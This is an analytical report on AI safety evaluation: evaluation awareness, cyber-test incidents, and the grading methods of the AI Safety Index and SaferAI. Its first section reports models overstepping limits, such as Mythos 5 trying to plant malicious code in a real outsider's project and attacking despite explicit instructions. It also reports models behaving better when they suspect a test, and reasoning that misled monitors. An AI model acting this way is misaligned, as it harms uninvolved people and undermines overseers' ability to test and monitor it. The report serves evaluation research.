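Behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of behaviour in use if a model can tell the two apart. Researchers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, asking the model directly, or training a simple classifier (a probe) on its internal activity.

These methods can give very different results. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for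 guessing. But a probe may respond to differences in style that don't affect the model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena, which seems right given how much the measures differ.

Language models sometimes remark on being tested during ordinary use too, so a count of such remarks in a test needs a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam made these remarks in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test, where Beam's behaviour may therefore be less representative of its behaviour in use. According to the report, a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

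Some experiments change a model's awareness of being evaluated to see whether its behaviour changes too. *The Evaluation Differential* describes one by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated, it took fewer. This is direct evidence that awareness of being evaluated can improve a safety score.

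*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other experiments that found weaker or less consistent effects of evaluation awareness. In one, by Abdelnabi and Salem, the effect varied between models in both size and direction. In another, Knecht and colleagues added or removed written remarks about testing and found little or no change in the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Deckenbach and colleagues suggest that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even if they never mention a test. If so, editing the remarks would miss much of the effect. The results are too mixed to support a standard correction, such as adding five points to every failure rate.

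A more promising approach is to make the test more realistic. In a simulated deployment, researchers take the openings of real, anonymized conversations and have the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares this method with traditional alignment tests. For GPT-5.2, signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the traditional tests as in real use, while their rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

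Souly and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from an unconvincing environment from awareness that comes from the task itself (summarized in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). Better simulation can fix the environment, but an unexpected chance to cover up a fraud may look like a test even in a convincing simulated office.

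### When the score and awareness both rise

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The improvement could come from better alignment, or from the models recognizing tests more often and behaving well when they do. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to alignment.

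The two explanations can overlap. A model that checks why a stranger's software project is part of its exercise is more likely both to detect that the exercise is odd and to leave the project alone. Some of that caution might then carry over to real use.

There is some evidence of real improvement. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly cited harm or the limits of the task in their reasoning, but a model that suspects a test might write the same thing. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. That is better evidence of a real change, though it concerns reasoning and not attacks.

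GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but seemingly for quite different reasons. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. This is inability that looks like safety, and it suggests that a more capable successor might do worse.

Awareness of being tested can also make a score worse than it should be. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that treats everything in a test as fake may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. This might help explain why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's exercises but was better at staying within its authorized scope in OpenAI's own tests. The tests also differ in many other ways, so neither result settles which model is safer in use.

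Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Astra's attacks exceeded the limits of its task even if the targets were fake. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems sensible, because models have also said they were in a simulation while attacking real people.

### What models said and what they did

One such attack took place in July 2026, when AISI was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious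 code into a software project run by a real person unconnected with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

AISI (2026) published an account of its investigation that October, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the details. The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that its target was real. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model resume the task from each edited summary, with simulated tools to prevent harm, or asked it about the target.

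After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's responses called an attack harmful and out of scope. But the model kept attacking when it resumed the task, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected a test. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

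This result counts against using tests that ask a model to judge a situation to predict its behaviour. Mythos 5 would have done well on a questionnaire about this scenario, but its answers would not have predicted its conduct. One plausible reason is that the question itself draws attention to harm, which a model may never consider on its own during a long task. Of the runs in which models attacked, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

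The experiment covers only cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack systems, so the size of the gap may be quite different in settings such as customer service. Another weakness is that the edited summaries sometimes contradicted themselves. Still, a test of judgement should not replace a test of conduct unless someone has shown that their results agree.

### Tests that reached real systems

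In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and got into a real company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered user data at a company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

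These accidents allow a rare comparison between a developer's safety testing and what its models did to real targets. Anthropic reports that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. This was a gap in coverage that running more of the existing tests would not have fixed.

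In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When it replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning misled them into concluding that nothing was real.

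Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the target was real. When replayed from a point in the incident, it acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the information that affected this model most.

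Anthropic then built a simulation of the incidents' main features. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the rates were 60% for Mythos 5 and 1% or less for the other two. The exercises and definitions of harm differ, so the figures need not match, but both groups were trying to recreate similar events, and their rates for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more. Both results support ranking Mythos 5 as the worst of the three, but neither can safely be used to forecast how often the newer models would attack a real target.

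Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running. It says that how to build alignment tests that represent deployment is an open research problem.

### Comparing predictions with behaviour after release

Direct comparisons of pre-release results with behaviour after release are rare. Simulated deployments are a promising basis for such comparisons because they start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports rates of evaluation awareness that suggest a model has less reason to change its behaviour in these simulations than in a traditional test. But similar rates of awareness in simulation and real use do not show that bad behaviour is equally common in both.

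A direct check would be to forecast how often a new model will show each kind of bad behaviour, then count the cases in real traffic after release. A high correlation between forecast and observed rates would not be enough, because reusing the previous model's rates could also produce one if some kinds of bad behaviour are always far more common than others. A harder test is whether the method predicts which behaviours will become more or less common with the new model. Simulated deployment also depends on past conversations, so it provides little evidence about new products or about users who change what they ask for.

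Rare behaviour is hard to predict even with a realistic test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 representative tasks, its true rate could still be about one in 18,000. At that rate, it would occur around 55 times a day in a service that handled a million tasks a day.

AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. It does not conclude that the models would never do this, because it tried a limited number of scenarios and the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

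Comparing test results with behaviour in use is even harder for standard benchmarks such as HarmBench. It would require many models with both a benchmark score and a count of harmful responses in real traffic. Developers hold the traffic data, but each has only a few models, and they may not count harm in the same way. Several developers would have to agree on a definition of harm and let an outside group apply it to their logs.

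## How the AI Safety Index calculates a developer's grade

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer's models behave in real use, so groups that grade developers rely mainly on what the companies publish and what journalists find out. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, each covering one practice, disclosure or outcome. In this fourth edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

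### From evidence to grades

The institute chose companies mainly by their place on a public leaderboard of model capability, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, including model documentation, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey about matters that developers rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

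The staff sorted the evidence into six domains. The last column below shows how much each indicator would count towards the overall score if reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Nominal weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing, bug bounties | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | 1.9% |
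| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How published policies identify and limit severe risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, lobbying | 1.7% |

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies from A+ to F. Most are professors of computer science or AI governance, and one founded an advocacy group for AI regulation. Each graded only the domains within their expertise. The institute gave them a short description of each letter grade but no weights for the indicators within a domain.

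In Risk Assessment, for example, a B means robust assessments with limited external review, and a C means partial assessments with little external input. Anthropic had run several kinds of dangerous-capability test on Claude Opus 4.7, let the UK AI Security Institute test it before release, and offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But it had not run a controlled trial of whether Opus 4.7 helps people cause harm, although it had done so for the previous model, and it reported no independent review of its own evaluations. The reviewers' grades for Anthropic averaged a C+. The staff found almost nothing to record for Mistral, which received an F.

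None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its evaluations, and none had run such a trial on the model under assessment. Two of the six indicators in this domain therefore don't distinguish between the companies, and they would add nothing to a pure ranking. But the institute grades against absolute standards, so that expectations don't depend on a company's size or location, and it makes sense under that approach to keep an indicator that every company fails.

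### The scorecard

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
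| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

To get the scores, the institute converts each letter to a number on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains:

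S = (1/6) × Σ_d [ (1/n_d) × Σ_r g_dr ]

- S is the company's overall score.
- g_dr is the grade that reviewer r gave the company in domain d.
- n_d is the number of reviewers who graded that domain.

If four reviewers gave a company C, C+, C+ and B- in one domain, its domain score would be (2.0 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.7) / 4 = 2.325, a C+. That domain would contribute a sixth of 2.325, or about 0.39, to the overall score.

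### Rounding and OpenAI's lower grade

The published overall grades appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its grade is a C+. The domain grades seem to be rounded down too. Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55, less than its overall score of 2.66, and the other eight companies' overall scores also exceed the average of their domain grades.

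Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but it affects the headline grades. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, only Mistral would fail. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-.

OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and 2026 editions. Its score dropped from 2.31, just above the 2.30 boundary between the two grades, to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its letter grade did not change. The 2026 report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text describing the results.

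One reviewer could have reversed the change in OpenAI's grade. In a domain graded by all seven reviewers, if one had raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by 1/42, or about 0.024, roughly enough for a C+. In a domain graded by only three, the same increase would have added 0.056.

Letter grades also hide differences within a domain. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba, even though the two received the same letter in five domains and Alibaba did better in the sixth, Governance. An F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7, and the other letters cover ranges of 0.3 or 0.4, so Z.ai must have been ahead by small amounts that the letters don't show. Publishing domain scores to two decimal places would show these differences without revealing any individual reviewer's grades.

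### How much each indicator counts

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten, which produces some odd nominal weights. Whistleblowing nominally accounts for 12.5% of the overall score because three of the four Governance indicators concern it. Testing for dangerous capabilities is one of six indicators in Risk Assessment and nominally accounts for 2.8%.

Few people would choose those weights deliberately, but the institute lets reviewers set their own weights within each domain so that they can emphasize what they consider most critical. This avoids a common fault of checklists, in which a company can make up for a serious failure with several trivial successes. The institute acknowledges that it also makes grading somewhat less consistent between reviewers and between domains.

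The reviewers clearly used this freedom in Current Harms. On the four sets of benchmarks in that domain, xAI matched or beat Google:

| Benchmark result | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |

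Google got a C in the current harms domain and xAI got an F. In their comments, the reviewers pointed to the mass generation of sexualized images, including images of minors, with xAI's Grok. Google also watermarks its output, while the staff found no watermarking at xAI. A fixed formula that gave benchmarks four-ninths of the domain's weight would have brought the two companies' grades much closer together, and it's hard to argue that those grades would have described current harm better.

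Reviewers' discretion worked less well for military use, a new indicator in the same domain. The evidence covers all nine companies, most of which have defence contracts or face allegations of military ties. According to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the others without saying so, but if not, they held Anthropic to a standard they did not apply to its competitors.

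### Leaving out one domain at a time

A simple test of a composite score is to drop one component and see whether the ranking changes. The exact calculation is impossible here without numerical domain scores, but each domain's letter grade limits what its score could be. These limits and the overall scores are enough to settle most comparisons between developers.

| Domain left out | Effect on the ranking |
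|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Z.ai and Alibaba may swap |
| Current Harms | xAI probably rises from seventh to fifth; Z.ai and Alibaba may swap, as may DeepSeek and Mistral |
| Safety Frameworks | Z.ai and Alibaba may swap, as may xAI and DeepSeek |
| Existential Safety | Z.ai and Alibaba may swap |
| Governance and Accountability | No change |
| Information Sharing | Z.ai and Alibaba may swap |

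The top four companies keep their places whichever domain is left out. Weighting the domains by their number of indicators instead of equally, so that Information Sharing counts for 27% and Governance for 11%, does not seem to change the order either, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba.

xAI's position is less secure. Without Current Harms, its total would exceed Z.ai's and Alibaba's if its F in that domain stood for a score below about 0.3, and possibly even if the score was as high as 0.6. Whether xAI is better or worse than the two Chinese companies depends largely on how much weight a reader gives to the Grok incident.

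The letter grades are more sensitive than the ranks to which domains are included. Every company received a D+ or lower for Existential Safety, which lowers every overall score. Without that domain, Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI would get a C+. The institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover existential risk strategy, but it argues that the Index should highlight the subject because planning ahead for existential risk has become a pressing need, as leading AI researchers and governance experts have stressed. The finding that no company scored above a C+ depends on including this domain, so a reader who accepts the institute's argument should also accept the lower grades.

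### Agreement between reviewers

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but it prevents outsiders from checking how much the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The 2026 report also does not say how many reviewers graded each domain. The December 2025 edition required at least three.

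In their comments on Governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Both views are understandable, but they lead to different grades for the same lack of information. Such choices matter most at the bottom of the scale, where dropping from D- to F lowers the score by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for every other step.

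Without the grades, the best an outsider can do is assume a plausible amount of disagreement and work out what it would imply. Suppose that some reviewers are harsher than others, but that each grades all nine companies in a domain, so that harshness cancels out in comparisons. Suppose that, apart from harshness, their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is one or two steps on the letter scale. Suppose also that four reviewers grade each domain and that their errors are independent. Then:

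- the standard error of a domain score is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25
- the standard error of an overall score is 0.25 / √6 ≈ 0.10
- the standard error of the gap between two companies is 0.10 × √2 ≈ 0.14

A gap between two companies' scores would have to exceed about 0.28 to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38), Google's over Meta (0.69) and Meta's over Z.ai (0.44) all exceed this, while OpenAI's lead over Google (0.27) falls just short. From fifth place down, no company is clearly ahead of the one below it (Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01), though Z.ai is clearly ahead of DeepSeek, by 0.41.

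Under these assumptions, OpenAI's C is also hard to distinguish from a C+. If its average score across an endless series of such panels were 2.28, a single panel would still give it 2.30 or more about 40% of the time.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because a reviewer who thinks well of a company may grade it kindly in every domain. In the extreme case, the same four people grade all six domains and each makes the same error in every one. Averaging across domains then removes no noise, and the threshold rises to about 0.69. Google's lead over Meta would be about equal to that threshold, and the order within the top three would be uncertain, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still be clearly ahead of Meta.

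A conventional reliability coefficient would be very high under either set of assumptions, about 0.99 under the first and 0.91 under the second, because the scores range so widely, from 0.33 to 2.66. A high coefficient would not be a reason to trust the order of two companies with adjacent scores. The institute could help readers more by publishing the spread of grades for each company and domain, without naming the reviewers.

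### Benchmark results and errors in the evidence

Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are sets of benchmarks. One is HELM Safety, whose HarmBench component does not measure a single attribute. This is a smaller problem for the Index than for HELM's own leaderboard, because HELM Safety nominally counts for only 1.9% of a company's score, so a change of one full letter on it moves that score by about 0.02. The institute included the Center for AI Safety's dashboard partly because its tests correlate weakly with general capability. It also advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, because benchmarks miss harms such as chatbot-related self-harm.

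Some of the benchmark figures look wrong. Google's model scores 0.00 on BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33, so the zero probably reflects a failed run or answers that the scoring program could not read. Google's HELM average of 0.87 is correct only if BBQ is left out, and including it would give 0.70. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also well below chance, but it is included in Mistral's average of 0.67. Leaving it out would raise that average to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek's. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must also be wrong if it averages the four category scores listed beneath it, because all four are higher, from 0.81 to 0.85.

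The survey evidence contains similar mistakes. OpenAI's published answer about whether it changed its model after safety testing is about Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeats Google's answer word for word. The sheet on incidents attributes survey answers about emergency response to Alibaba, which did not return the survey. These answers may be Z.ai's.

None of this is likely to change a company's score by more than a few hundredths of a point. That makes little difference to most of the ranking, but it is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, and about as much as OpenAI needed to keep its C+.

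The evidence for a company's grade can come from different models. The staff used Grok 4.1 for Risk Assessment, Grok 4.2 for fine-tuning safeguards and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. For DeepSeek, they used V4 in some domains and V3.2 in Information Sharing. This is acceptable in a grade for a company, whose practices extend over many models, but it means that the grade doesn't describe the safety record of any single product. Meta's newest model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so its D- for Current Harms must be based on other evidence, such as a $375 million jury verdict over child safety on Meta's platforms.

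### The institute's survey and statement

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company completed the survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The December 2025 report describes the statement as "issued by FLI". The 2026 report's definition of the indicator calls it an open letter with a broad coalition of supporters and doesn't mention the institute's role.

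The institute argues that answering the survey is a form of transparency because the survey asks for information that companies do not otherwise disclose. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. The institute also argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint.

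The survey fits this domain better than endorsement of a ban does. Endorsing a ban is a policy position, and a company could disclose everything about its models while opposing one. The domain's full title, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", makes room for policy positions, but one grade then covers both disclosure and policy. An A on the grading scale requires both detailed disclosures and public support for stronger safety standards, so it's unclear what grade a reviewer should give a very open company that lobbies against regulation.

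If reviewers weighed the domain's ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on either the survey or the statement would add 0.07 to a company's overall score, and doing so on both would add 0.13. That is small compared with most gaps between companies, but it could easily decide fifth place. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither. Both companies got a D for the domain, so it can account for a difference of at most 0.05 in their overall scores, which is still five times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba.

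Answering the survey may also affect a company's grade in other ways. In both 2025 and 2026, five companies answered, and they took the top five places. Between the two years, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

This pattern has at least three plausible explanations. Companies with better practices have more to gain from answering, answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and answering earns credit directly. Only the first would make the pattern a sign of real differences in safety. To distinguish these explanations, the institute could ask some reviewers to grade the companies without seeing the survey answers, then compare their grades with the other reviewers' grades.

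### What public evidence leaves out

The institute says its main limitation is that it depends on public information. Companies decide what to disclose, so a reviewer often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely says little about them. The institute tried to choose indicators on which it could see meaningful differences between companies, and left out important practices on which it could not, such as spending on the security of model weights. It also cannot verify most of what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

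The index would underrate a careful but secretive company and overrate one that writes good policies but ignores them. The indicators on incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers partly correct for the overrating. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

Chinese developers must follow national rules on matters such as content labelling and incident reporting, so they may have less reason to publish the kind of voluntary policies that American companies do. To help reviewers account for this, the institute gave them a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It also listed relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws, but told reviewers to treat these as background, not as grading criteria.

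The grades also rely only on evidence available by June 3, 2026. That cutoff came before the UK AI Security Institute's July incident with Claude Mythos 5 and before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other real systems. A buyer who consults the Index in December will see grades based on what was public six months earlier.

### The panel's outlook and Mistral's objection

Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the index's web page.

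Reviewers may hold strong views because of the evidence, so those views don't by themselves make a grade wrong. But a panel with a shared outlook could agree closely and still grade more harshly than other qualified experts would, which limits what agreement between the reviewers would prove, even if the institute published it. Harshness applied equally to every company would lower all the grades without changing the ranking. The claim that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead of the rest is therefore more reliable than the claim that even they deserve no better than a C+. The absolute scales don't rule out such harshness, because they rely on words such as "robust" and "partial" that a more lenient panel could interpret differently.

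Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes open-source developers. The company releases its models' weights, so customers can add the safety controls that suit them and outsiders can examine the models. It also thinks that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing its models' safeguards, so publishing a model's weights can lower the company's score, because removal is very difficult to prevent once the weights are public. But open weights help a company's score on the privacy indicator, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Even if Mistral went from an F to an A on the safeguards indicator, its overall score would rise by only 0.07, to about 0.40, and it would still be last. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its leading model, but it received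 a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral received an F. Mistral's other failing grades have more to do with what it has not published. It signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include publishing a safety framework, but it has not yet released one.

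## Grades for safety documents, and why raters rank companies differently

Mistral's lack of a safety framework counted against it in the AI Safety Index, where frameworks are one of six domains. Some raters grade only the framework. Such a grade measures what a company has committed to in writing, but not whether it keeps those commitments. It may not even measure whether the commitments would work if kept.

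These commitments have begun to matter legally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, but a company can only violate a commitment that is fairly specific.

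### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Their 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company lists known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
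- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and which measurable warning signs trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, including security against theft of the model, and checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who audits them and what the company discloses.

Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. The top two levels are 90% and 100%. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be.

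One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The revision makes the scores more consistent, but readers can't tell from the final figures how closely two people working separately would have agreed. Outsiders can at least dispute individual scores, because the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each one.

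### How a passage becomes a number

Meta's framework describes how the company uses threat modelling to develop scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, and how it maps the causal pathways that could lead there. The framework also sets out the scenarios, including one in which AI carries out an entire attack on a company network that has all its security updates and requires multi-factor authentication. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the 12.

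The scale has no 41% grade, so this figure must be an average over several criteria. Meta earned credit for publishing concrete scenarios and pathways but lost marks because, like every other company, it gives no probability or severity for them. No company commits to updating its risk models with what it learns from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and none scored above 10% for this.

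Scoring is simpler where a criterion covers one thing, such as whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic documents a similar position in detail and got 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention a related role without describing it and got 25%. The median score was 0%. If this criterion has an average weight, the 50-point gap between Anthropic and Microsoft contributes 50/65, or about 0.8 points, to the difference in their overall scores.

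### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
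| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. This is good evidence that higher scores are practical, since at least one company has already made each of these commitments. The figure is probably a little too high, because the best of 12 scores on a criterion will often be one where the scorers were generous.

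The order of closely ranked companies depends on which criteria are included and how each is scored. If governance is left out, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 33% to 29%, G42 falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie. With governance included, Meta leads Google DeepMind by only about three-quarters of a point. Raising a company's score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to its total, so two such increases for Google DeepMind could erase Meta's lead.

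### What 34% means

Nobody has shown how a company's score on this benchmark relates to the probability of an accident. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has a 34% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the scores don't show that its framework is three times as protective as Magic's. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in a field this young.

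Even a score of 100% would not guarantee a good framework, because the criteria check whether a process exists, not whether it is well designed. A company gets credit for defining the level of capability at which it will add safeguards, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit, even if it then hires a poor auditor. The scale's upper levels are confusing because they describe implementation that "appears thorough" or shows "mastery", which a policy document can't establish.

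The score underrates companies that do more than they promise. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues say that if the current framework doesn't mention this practice, they can't tell whether it continues, so they count only what the framework includes. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, did count research papers and model documentation. Excluding these sources is fairer to companies that publish less, but it makes the score reflect actual practice less closely. Worry about fines may also lower scores, because it gives lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in a framework.

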